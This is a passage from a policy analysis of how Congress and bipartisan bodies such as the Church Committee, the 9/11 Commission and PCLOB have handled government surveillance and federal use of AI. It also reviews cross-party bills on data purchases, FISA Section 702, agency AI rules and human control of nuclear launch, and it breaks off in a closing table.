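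| Proposal | Form | Main subjects | Government's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird | Commission of legislators and outsiders | Government capacity, duties of companies, information sharing, alliances | Not among the four questions |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee | Automated AI research | Not the stated focus |
| Gallego | Senate select committee with subpoena power | Security, jobs, children, privacy, civil rights, elections, energy | Not listed, though privacy and civil rights could include it |
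| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | AI in general, alongside existing committees | Not mentioned |
| Warner, Rounds, Obernolte and Jacobs | Statutory commission | Jobs, education, competitiveness | Yes, as something to evaluate and encourage |

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that Congress should hire its own experts and rebuild the technology office that advised members until Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Permanent staff could study police or military AI without needing both parties to sign the result, but members could ignore their findings as easily as a commission's.

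### Who would check the inspectors

The missing question about government matters more in 2026 than it did when the NSCAI reported, because several new proposals would give officials power over AI development. Baird wants independent reviewers inside AI companies and a government safety review without waiting for her commission to meet. Hickenlooper suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. To enforce such a ban, someone would need to see what companies are training and be able to stop it. President Trump had already signed an executive order on June 2 that asks companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop.

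Suppose a company refuses to sell the government a tool for monitoring protesters. The office that reviews the company's next model then keeps finding technical reasons to delay it. The evidence is secret and each month of delay helps the company's rivals, so the company may give in without anyone issuing an unlawful order. The office would also see the most capable models before the public did, and could pass what it learned to the police or the intelligence agencies.

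Companies can also back down because they are unsure what the law requires. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how Anthropic withdrew models from all its users to avoid the risk of non-compliance. The forum concludes that a clear statute would help both sides. A clear statute would do so if it limited what officials may demand as well as what companies must do.

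The June draft has a few protections against this kind of abuse. Private auditors would do much of the inspecting, and Trahan's office says the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" because states could enforce the rules too. But state enforcement mainly guards against a federal government that does too little. A state attorney general could sue a company that federal officials had let off, but would have no obvious way to help a company those officials were treating unfairly.

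The draft would also give the commerce secretary the power to choose CAISI's director, set minimum standards by rule and update key definitions in the law. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, who was about to become Speaker, promised an investigation into what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department over the chipmaker Nvidia. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) quote his statement in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. The statement shows that a leading member of Congress already distrusts the department that would supervise AI companies, though an accusation by a political opponent doesn't prove that Lutnick did anything wrong.

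### The case for a narrow remit

Supporters of these proposals have reasons to leave government use of AI for later. If automated research could produce systems that nobody controls, a delay of months matters, and a commission with six months cannot also settle surveillance law. A catastrophe might also be permanent, whereas some surveillance abuses can be stopped and their victims compensated.

A wider remit could also make agreement harder. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee where Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite worry, that AI systems might keep American forces from lethal action because a model judged it immoral. His objection bears directly on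 the concern about officials who could refuse orders, because he saw the ability to refuse as a defect in a weapon. A commission with members like both of them would struggle to agree on the subject.

Congressional committees could do the work instead. Their Democratic chairs will have subpoena power from January 3, and Hendrix and Jackson list surveillance, the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency among the subjects the chairs plan to investigate.

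The June draft left out most limits on the government's own use of AI and still failed to win over either the House Democrats' commission or the White House, which weakens the argument from agreement. Much of the disagreement was over preemption and the burden on companies, and dropping the task force's notice-and-appeal proposal addressed neither. The planned investigations can uncover what this administration did, but Republicans will probably see them as an attack on a Republican president, which is the problem bipartisan bodies are supposed to solve.

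The argument from urgency also applies to checks on these powers. If Congress creates a power to inspect or halt training in the spring of 2027, officials will start using it long before a later commission could recommend limits. A commission could address this without taking on all of surveillance law if Baird's list included a fifth question, about what records, outside review and appeals should apply to any agency that gains power over AI development. Neither party knows who will win the presidential election in November 2028 and hold these powers after January 2029, so members who could not agree on limits for President Trump might still agree on limits that begin with his successor.

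## The Church Committee, the 9/11 Commission and the privacy board

None of the AI bodies recommended a firm limit on how the police or the intelligence agencies use AI. Three bodies from outside AI policy suggest that it would be wrong, or at least incomplete, to explain this by saying that a bipartisan body cannot agree to criticise the executive. They are a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks, and the privacy board that grew out of one of that commission's recommendations.

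### The Church Committee

In December 1974, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate responded on January 27, 1975, by creating a select committee of six Democrats and five Republicans. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* lists Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, as chairman and John Tower, a Texas Republican, as vice chairman. The members ranged from Walter Mondale, a liberal who became vice president in 1977, to Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican nominee for president in 1964.

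The Senate told the Church Committee to look for specific wrongdoing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists among its subjects illegal domestic CIA operations, the FBI's intelligence work against American citizens, and the Huston Plan, a 1970 White House scheme for burglaries, wiretaps and mail opening aimed at dissidents. The committee had subpoena power. The Senate resolution, which the committee reprinted in an appendix, also let it take testimony with fewer members present than it needed for other business. It heard about 800 witnesses.

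The final report of April 1976 describes large-scale abuses. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a civil rights leader. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of telegrams from private companies. The Internal Revenue Service had kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and had started some tax investigations for political reasons. The agencies did all this with clerks and paper files, and Church worried about what better technology would allow. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) quotes him saying in a television interview that the capacity already existed "to make tyranny total in America".

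Both parties could accept these findings partly because both shared the blame. The abuses took place under Democratic and Republican presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon, and Nixon had already resigned. But the committee was also willing to defy the sitting president. It published an interim report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders after Gerald Ford, a Republican, asked it not to.

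Two Republicans, Tower and Goldwater, refused to sign the final report. Mondale and two other Democrats complained that the CIA had used secrecy rules to remove embarrassing passages. The committee printed their separate views with the report. The majority did not need every signature, so it had no reason to weaken its findings to satisfy Goldwater.

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. For wiretapping, the concern about state surveillance passed all five tests. The Church Committee named the concern, blamed American agencies and recommended a specific duty. Congress then enacted a duty that binds the executive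 and is still in force, though with later exceptions.

Other reforms were weaker. Ford issued an executive order banning political assassination, and his attorney general wrote guidelines for the FBI's domestic investigations, but later attorneys general loosened those guidelines. Congress never passed the general charter that reformers wanted for the intelligence agencies. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the committee with helping to make illegal surveillance the exception rather than the routine. The university has an institute named after Church, so the paper may be generous to him, but FISA and the two permanent committees are substantial results.

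### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 with five members from each party. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, was chairman, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, was vice chairman. The commission could issue a subpoena if Kean and Hamilton agreed or if six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone. It still subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Pentagon and New York City. All ten members signed the report in July 2004.

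The 9/11 Commission's main complaint was that the agencies had failed to put together what each of them knew. The commission proposed a single director over the intelligence agencies, a national counterterrorism centre and much wider sharing of information.

A private group had already worked on the last of these ideas. In April 2002, before the commission existed, the Markle Foundation convened a task force on national security in the information age. Baird, then the foundation's chief executive, recalls that within six months it had a plan to move the agencies from a "need to know" to a "need to share" while protecting civil liberties. She says agencies started to adopt the plan before the commission took it up. Baird is describing her own foundation's success to argue for an AI commission, but the task force had linked new government capabilities to safeguards before the commission did.

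The 9/11 commissioners also recognised that asking the government to collect and combine more information about people would shift power towards it. They wrote that this shift called for an "enhanced system of checks and balances", a phrase that the court opinion in *Travis LeBlanc v. United States* quotes. They found no office responsible for protecting civil liberties across the whole government, so they recommended a board within the executive branch to do it. They also argued that the executive should have to show that each new power improves security and has adequate supervision.

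The NSCAI later reasoned in much the same way when it asked for more AI in the intelligence agencies and more oversight of it. This bargain suits a bipartisan body because members who want stronger agencies and members who fear them each get something. But Congress may not deliver the added AI and the added oversight equally.

### How the board became independent

A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* would have given the privacy board five Senate-confirmed members with six-year terms. The law Congress passed in December 2004 created a new intelligence director but initially put the board inside the president's office and let the president dismiss its members at will. In 2007 White House officials made extensive changes to the board's first annual report, and its only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest.

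Later that year Congress rebuilt the board, PCLOB, as an independent agency. The Senate now confirms all five members, they serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress also deleted the wording under which members served at the president's "pleasure", but it did not specify that the president could fire them only for good cause. Two members later pointed out the deletion in a court filing, summarised in MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025).

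The new board had no members for more than four years, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. Its first full-time chairman, David Medine, took office in May 2013, nearly nine years after the commission had recommended a board. A few days later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, which became an urgent subject for the board.

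### A divided board on telephone records

Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records showed who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

On January 23, 2014, the board voted three to two that the programme was unlawful and should end. The majority, Medine, Patricia Wald and James Dempsey, reasoned that records of everyone's calls could not all be "relevant" to an investigation, that the law did not let the government order companies to hand over new records every day, and that it authorised the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. They also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States.

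The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's reading of the law reasonable, and judges on the FISA court had repeatedly approved the programme. Both also defended the programme as important to national security, according to FCW's *Review board to Obama* (2014). They still supported some changes, such as keeping the records for a shorter time.

The 234-page report included their disagreement, as PBS's *Panel says NSA phone data collection illegal* noted, but publishing a dissent does not guarantee it equal treatment. Cook complained that the majority had assigned all of the permanent staff's time to its own text and kept revising that text until it went to the printer, which she said had made an equally full reply impossible. In *Senator Grassley’s Questions for the Record*, Grassley (2014) asked Medine to answer the complaint.

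The vote followed party lines, but party loyalty does not explain it. The three Democrats called a programme run by Barack Obama's Democratic administration unlawful, and the two Republicans defended the administration. Obama had nominated the three Democrats, but they went further than he wanted. Six days earlier he had ordered changes to the programme that left the collection in place.

Congress took 16 months to act. Common Dreams (2015) reported that in early 2015 the board reviewed its recommendations and listed the first, to end the programme, as not implemented. Section 215 was due to expire that June, which forced Congress to decide. In May a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise the collection. On June 2 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection and required the government to request records using a specific search term, such as a telephone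 number.

Members of Congress later credited the board's report with a role in the reform, in a court brief that the Brennan Center published. They were arguing for the board's independence, so they had a reason to stress its influence. Snowden's leak, the expiry date and the appeals court probably mattered more. But the report was still useful despite the dissents, because it gave legislators a detailed legal argument from people who had seen the classified evidence.

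A second split had less effect. Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages from Americans who write to them. In 2023 the board divided on party lines, The Cyber Post reports, with the Democratic majority in favour of requiring a court's approval before officials search the collection for Americans' messages. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 without that requirement. Legislators could more easily treat the 2023 majority's call for a stricter law as a matter of opinion than the 2014 majority's finding that a programme broke the law.

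### The removals of January 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the board had one Republican, Beth Williams, and three Democrats, Edward Felten, Travis LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. The White House demanded that the Democrats resign, then removed them and left Williams in place.

The board needs three members for a quorum. Franklin's and Felten's terms were about to end anyway, but Felten could have stayed for up to a year while the administration found a replacement, according to The Record. So without the removals, Felten, LeBlanc and Williams could have kept the board working.

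LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. He accepted that the statute does not expressly stop the president from firing members, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported, but he thought Congress had implied a limit by designing a nonpartisan board of experts. He wrote that if the president could fire members freely, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

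The administration appealed, and the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order during the appeal. The judges thought the government would probably win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they reasoned that senior officers normally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and that this one does not. The sentence that Congress left out in 2007 was therefore important to the court's decision.

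In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The same day, the justices protected Federal Reserve governors. Masnick attacked that exception as unprincipled in *humphrey’s executor*.

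LeBlanc and Felten now have a harder case, because the Constitution may not allow Congress to protect the board's members even if it meant to. They might still argue that PCLOB differs from the Federal Trade Commission because it only investigates and advises, and cannot fine a company or write a binding rule. On November 13, James still urged the appeals court to side with them (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Four days later, a panel of that court heard arguments about removals from two obscure boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). PCLOB was probably one of them, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

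A court victory might not restore the board's quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but the extra year Felten could have served would have ended in January 2026. That would leave LeBlanc and Williams, one member short of a quorum.

The administration has treated at least one other bipartisan body more harshly. By July 2026 Trump had removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections (Blacksberg 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*).

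### What one member can do

Williams and the staff still work under rules that the full board adopted three months before the removals. PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) lets staff finish projects that the board started while it had a quorum. They can ask agencies for documents, interview people and publish a staff report, if every remaining member approves and the report states that no quorum voted for it. Williams can therefore block any report by herself. She can also advise the president and Congress in her own name.

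The board cannot issue its own reports or give official advice on laws and policies. It also cannot ask the attorney general for a subpoena, which was its only way to compel evidence from people outside the government. Staff cannot start new oversight projects, and if Williams left and nobody replaced her, they could not publish oversight reports.

These limits matter for AI because the NSCAI wanted agencies to show their AI systems to PCLOB before using them. If the FBI adopted a new system for tracking suspected terrorists in December 2026, PCLOB's staff could examine it only as part of an older project. Williams could comment, but as LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, a statement from one member is not a bipartisan review.

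In April 2026 the staff published a report that praised Section 702, which was due to expire that month. They found that recent reforms had improved compliance, but warned that the FBI might be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely and could miss threats. The FBI had made 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with more than 57,000 in 2023. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed the report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, pointed out that Williams had served in Trump's first administration.

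Williams opposed the 2023 recommendation on court approval when a Democrat was president, so her views on Section 702 are not new, and critics may be too quick to assume that she writes whatever the administration wants. The staff have also criticised the FBI. In a later report, announced on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, they concluded that the bureau's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and does little to direct its resources. But they were criticising how well the FBI uses its powers, and with no Democrat on the board, nobody there can publish a dissent about whether the FBI should have those powers.

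### What the AI bodies lacked

These three bodies show that members of both parties can criticise the executive together and sometimes change the law. They had advantages that the AI bodies mostly lacked.

| | Church Committee | 9/11 Commission | PCLOB in 2014 | NSCAI, Senate forums, House task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Abuses by intelligence agencies | A failure by agencies to prevent an attack | A programme that a leak had exposed | Mostly future uses of AI |
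| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas | Subpoenas, with support from both parties | Only through the attorney general | None |
| Published dissent | Yes, and two members refused to sign | None | Two of five members | None |
| Could the president fire members? | No | Probably not, as Congress placed it in the legislative branch | Unclear then; the president did so in 2025 | Not the senators or House members |

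Documented events seem to have helped most. Once the Church Committee had the files on King, its members could argue about remedies but not about whether the FBI would do such a thing. The Senate's AI working group heard from Patel about the homeland security dossiers on protesters, but it had only one written statement and could not demand the department's files.

Commissions can also get such evidence without subpoenas. PCLOB's members had security clearances and a legal right to see agency records, and Snowden had already made the programme public. An AI commission without subpoenas might get the evidence it needs through similar access, if agencies could not refuse it.

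Published dissent helped the Church Committee and the privacy board (PCLOB) reach blunt conclusions. If the board had needed all five votes in 2014, it could have recommended shorter storage of telephone records but not an end to the programme. The 9/11 Commission reached its conclusions without dissent, but it left Congress to decide how much power the privacy board it recommended should have.

Protection from removal matters less for a temporary inquiry, especially one of legislators, than for the permanent office meant to enforce its recommendations. Trump could not have fired the members of the House task force for what they wrote. But any proposal that relies on a board inside the executive branch is now much weaker than it looked in 2021. A congressional intelligence committee, or a court that must approve a search, is harder for a president to disable.

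The comparison has an important limit. The Church Committee and PCLOB judged what agencies had already done, and the 9/11 Commission began with an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people. The AI bodies mostly had to decide which future dangers were plausible, and their members could reasonably disagree about that. The three older bodies are also probably not typical of bipartisan inquiries, because they are famous partly for having achieved something.

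A commission that looks ahead can still propose checks on the executive. The 9/11 Commission asked for a board without waiting for agencies to misuse the powers it wanted them to have. Some uses of AI are already in the past, and Congress could tell a new commission to start with one of them, such as the dossiers of 2020 or wrongful arrests after face recognition searches. Congress could give the commission the files on it before asking for general rules.

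## Cross-party bills to limit government surveillance and agency use of AI

A bill needs only a majority rather than everyone's signature, so Democrats who care about civil liberties and Republicans who distrust federal agencies can propose a firm limit that many of their colleagues would never accept in a joint report. Since 2023, such coalitions have proposed limits on buying personal data, searching intercepted messages, scoring citizens and launching nuclear weapons.

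### Data that agencies buy

Police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But they can buy similar records from data brokers, which collect them from phone apps. The NSCAI had left this gap to Congress and the courts.

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in July 2023. According to EPIC (2024), the act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant. Its cosponsors ranged from Andy Biggs and Thomas Massie, two of the most conservative Republicans in the House, to Pramila Jayapal, who then led the progressive Democrats.

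The act is about data, but it directly affects AI surveillance. Software can search a city's location records for every phone that was at a protest, but an agency has to get the records first. A rule about getting the records works however good the software becomes, so legislators don't have to predict the technology. The act doesn't cover records the government already holds, such as tax files, or footage from its own cameras.

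The House passed the act on April 17, 2024, by 219 votes to 199. The House Democratic Whip's *Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act* (2024) also records the votes on amendments. One, which failed by 176 votes to 246, would have removed much of the act's effect by letting agencies keep buying anything they could obtain without a warrant. Another, on exceptions for public records, public posts and licence-plate readers, passed on a voice vote, so police could probably have kept buying records of where people's cars had been.

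The bill reached the floor only because a group of Republicans had gained leverage by briefly blocking a separate surveillance bill. The Hill reports that negotiations with them produced the vote. The Senate received the bill the next day, but no similar group forced it to act, and ProPublica's *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* shows no major action after that.

Police organisations fought the bill, arguing in NAPO's *Law Enforcement Statement on House Passage* (2024) that it would take away legal and readily available tools for solving crimes, tracing drug networks and stopping mass violence. They have a point, since a marketing company could still buy records that a detective could not. But detectives, unlike marketing companies, can arrest people, and the bill would still have let them go to a judge for the records.

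### A tied vote on searching Americans' messages

Those Republicans had held up the 2024 renewal of Section 702. Officials can search the messages collected under Section 702 for a particular American by name, and Biggs proposed requiring a warrant first. His amendment had exceptions for imminent threats to life, searches with the person's consent and known signatures of cyberattacks, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series II* (2024).

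On April 12, 2024, an amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. In *HOUSE DIVIDED*, Bluey (2024) counted 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour, which leaves 86 Republicans and 126 Democrats against. The Federalist reported that Speaker Mike Johnson voted against the amendment, which would have passed if he had switched sides.

The House voted 269 to 153 for another amendment to the same bill, proposed by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican. It would require the FBI to tell Congress every quarter how many searches it had made for information about Americans, and let senior legislators attend the surveillance court's proceedings. Roy's amendment won 57 more votes than the one to require a judge's permission for such searches. The AI commissions' assessments and inventories likewise fared better than any prohibition.

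### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

The 2024 renewal lasted two years, so Congress debated the issue again under a Republican president. In April 2026, Republican defections blocked a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against.

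That bill added oversight measures but no warrant requirement. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told the House that the measures depended on the administration reporting its own misconduct. In a speech quoted by NOTUS, he complained that Congress was relying on the FBI director, Kash Patel, "to be the check and balance against Kash Patel". The Senate declined to take up the bill. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two chambers agreed on a 45-day extension instead.

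Members who wanted a warrant rule struggled even to get a vote on one. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and in *Vote No. 280*, from the same Congress, it considered whether to allow another warrant amendment from Biggs, this one to S. 1318. Roy and Ralph Norman, both Republicans, joined the four Democrats in favour. Six other Republicans voted no and one did not vote, so a warrant requirement lost on a tie for the second time.

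In June both chambers failed to pass another extension. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block it in the Senate on June 5, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*. Six days later the House voted 198 to 218 against a short extension, which needed two-thirds to pass. Only seven Democrats supported the bill and 19 Republicans opposed it, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*. Massie, one of the 19, said Republicans who wanted the bill to pass should add a warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

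The warrant coalition was not the only cause of the lapse. EPIC (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing floor votes on reforms. President Trump had also just chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after that, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Many Democrats may have opposed renewal more because of Pulte than because they wanted a warrant requirement.

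The lapse has also changed little so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), court orders issued before the repeal stay valid until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can continue collecting until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, they will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

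In November the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. Sledge reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrives in January. One option was to add it to the defence bill, the NDAA, which would force opponents to vote against the whole bill to stop it, and they might never get a separate vote on warrants. Congress had not settled the question by November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Ron Wyden, who has led the opposition in the Senate, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

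The votes also show how much the coalition depends on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 147 Democrats and 126 Republicans in the House voted to renew Section 702, according to Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024). In April 2026, under Trump, Democratic support fell to 42 and Republican support rose to about 190. The bills differed, but the change is too large for those differences to explain. Biggs, who has proposed a warrant requirement under both presidents, belongs to a much smaller group whose position does not depend on who is in office.

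### Rules for agencies' own AI

The PREPARED for AI Act covers how federal agencies buy and use AI. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in the Senate in June 2024, four weeks after the senators' AI working group published its roadmap. The bill's strictest rules apply to "high risk" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights, safety or access to services.

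Before using a system in this way, an agency would have to test it in a realistic setting, train staff to override it, and decide how people should be involved in its decisions. The agency would also have to give reasonable, plain-language notice and conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. These safeguards do not include the appeal that the House task force later recommended.

The bill would also ban three uses outright, one of which is social scoring. Since the Senate roadmap covers the same subject, the two texts are easy to compare:

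| | Senate roadmap, May 2024 | PREPARED for AI Act, December 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | Committees should "consider legislation to ban" it | "No agency may develop, procure, obtain, or use artificial intelligence for" it |
| Who must do something | Nobody | Federal agencies |
| What counts as social scoring | Not defined | Rating people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behaviour in several settings, or from their personal traits, in a way that may lead to discriminatory outcomes |
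| What would break the rule | Nothing could | An agency using such a rating |

The definition in the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) leaves a lot of room for dispute. Lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security could argue that the department's social media "risk scores" measure danger rather than trustworthiness, or that they don't lead to discrimination. An inspector general or a judge could decide whether the lawyers were right, but they couldn't find an agency in violation of the roadmap's sentence, because it imposes no duty on agencies.

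Another of the three bans would stop agencies from using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer people's political opinions, religion or union membership and then act against them. This ban restricts the purpose of the software, so it would apply even if the software made no mistakes. The House task force's chapter on civil rights has no rule of this kind. However, an agency could infer the same opinions from someone's purchases or reading habits without breaking the ban. The third ban covers software that reads emotions from faces.

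The safeguards for high-risk uses are weaker than the three bans, which allow no waivers. An agency's head could waive the safeguards for a particular use if they would seriously impede critical operations or would not be in the interests of national security. But the agency would have to explain the waiver to Congress within 15 days, and after a year it would have to meet the safeguards or stop the use. The larger weakness is that each agency's own AI officer would decide how much notice and human involvement was enough.

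The bill had bipartisan sponsors, but no Republican voted for it in committee. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 118-291* (2024) describes how the committee amended the bill in July 2024 to concentrate on high-risk uses and help small businesses compete for contracts. Every member present accepted those changes. The committee then approved the bill by 8 to 3. All three Republicans present voted against it, and four more recorded their opposition by proxy. Tillis, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, did not sit on the committee. The committee formally reported the bill on December 16, the day before the House task force published its report, and the bill expired in January without a vote of the full Senate.

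### Who launches a nuclear weapon

In April 2023 a small bipartisan group proposed to turn the NSCAI's advice on human control of nuclear weapons into law. Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Colorado Republican Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in the House, and Democrat Ed Markey led it in the Senate. The bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its targets, without meaningful human control.

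Congress did not pass that bill. In December 2024 it put a milder statement of policy into section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons can be carried out only through positive human action.

The statement is law and concerns American forces, but "should" is weaker than a spending ban, and the section sets no penalty. The statement does, however, protect human action in carrying out the order as well as in giving it, so officers who must act before a missile can leave its silo have a chance to refuse. This is probably the closest Congress has come to addressing the concern about AI replacing officials who could refuse orders, although it covers only one kind of order.

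### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought over two similar limits. Anthropic was willing to let the armed forces use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* recounts how a $200 million contract collapsed and the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin sided with it on First Amendment grounds, calling the government's treatment of the company retaliation.

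The failed bills matter because the Pentagon's formula, "every lawful use," depends on what the law permits. If an intelligence agency may buy Americans' location records without a warrant, feeding those records into Claude could well be a lawful use. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have made the purchase unlawful, and the Pentagon's formula would have excluded it. Without such a law, the limit depended on a contract clause.

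A contract is a poor place to set limits on military use of AI. Elected officials can reasonably object to letting a private company decide what the armed forces may do, and a company with a veto over military operations would itself be a case of concentrated power. The company could also drop its limits, or lose the work to a rival that asks for none. Lin's free speech ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its position but doesn't stop the Pentagon from buying a different model for the same purposes.

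Keeping people involved in lethal decisions also means that someone could refuse. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes the safeguard Anthropic wanted as keeping a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a strike. The benefit depends on how much that person knows and how long they have to decide. Someone who approves hundreds of targets an hour is unlikely to refuse many of them.

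In October senators from both parties proposed a bill on the Pentagon's use of the most advanced commercial models. It would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would give Congress information it now lacks, but voluntary guidance would not settle what the military may not do with AI, the question Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put stronger limits in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which might also revive Section 702.

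### Sharper text, few laws

The statement on nuclear weapons is the only limit described here that is in force, and it is the mildest. The House passed one strict bill, but the Senate ignored it. Biggs's proposal lost by a single vote, and Peters and Tillis's never got a vote of the full Senate. An advocate who relied on cross-party bills instead of commissions would have little to show for the past three years.

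The failure of these bills to become law is weaker evidence against sharp wording than it seems. Most bills die in Congress, including vague ones, and the roadmap's suggestion about social scoring produced no law either. These bills also had problems besides their wording. Party leaders control what reaches the floor, and a coalition drawn from the edges of both parties seldom includes them. Its members can block a bill that leaders need, as they did with Section 702 in June, but it is much harder to get their own bill through both chambers and past a president whose agencies it would restrain.

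A cross-party coalition to limit surveillance has its best chance when surveillance powers are about to expire. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, when the law authorising it was about to expire, and the court orders that allow surveillance under Section 702 to continue run out in March 2027. If Congress renews Section 702 in the defence bill before then, without a warrant requirement, the coalition will lose that leverage until the next expiry date.

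## Why some concerns weaken or vanish in consensus reports

The table shows the last of the five tests that each concern passed: (1) the report names the concern, (2) the report applies it to American actors, (3) the report sets out a specific duty, (4) the duty would bind the executive, and (5) the duty is in force as law.

| | State surveillance | AI replacing officials | Control by a few firms | Capture by insiders |
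|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | 5, for small parts of its proposals | None, except on nuclear launch | 2 | None |
| Senate roadmap, 2024 | 2, for social scoring only | 2, as questions for committees | 2, as a problem for start-ups | None |
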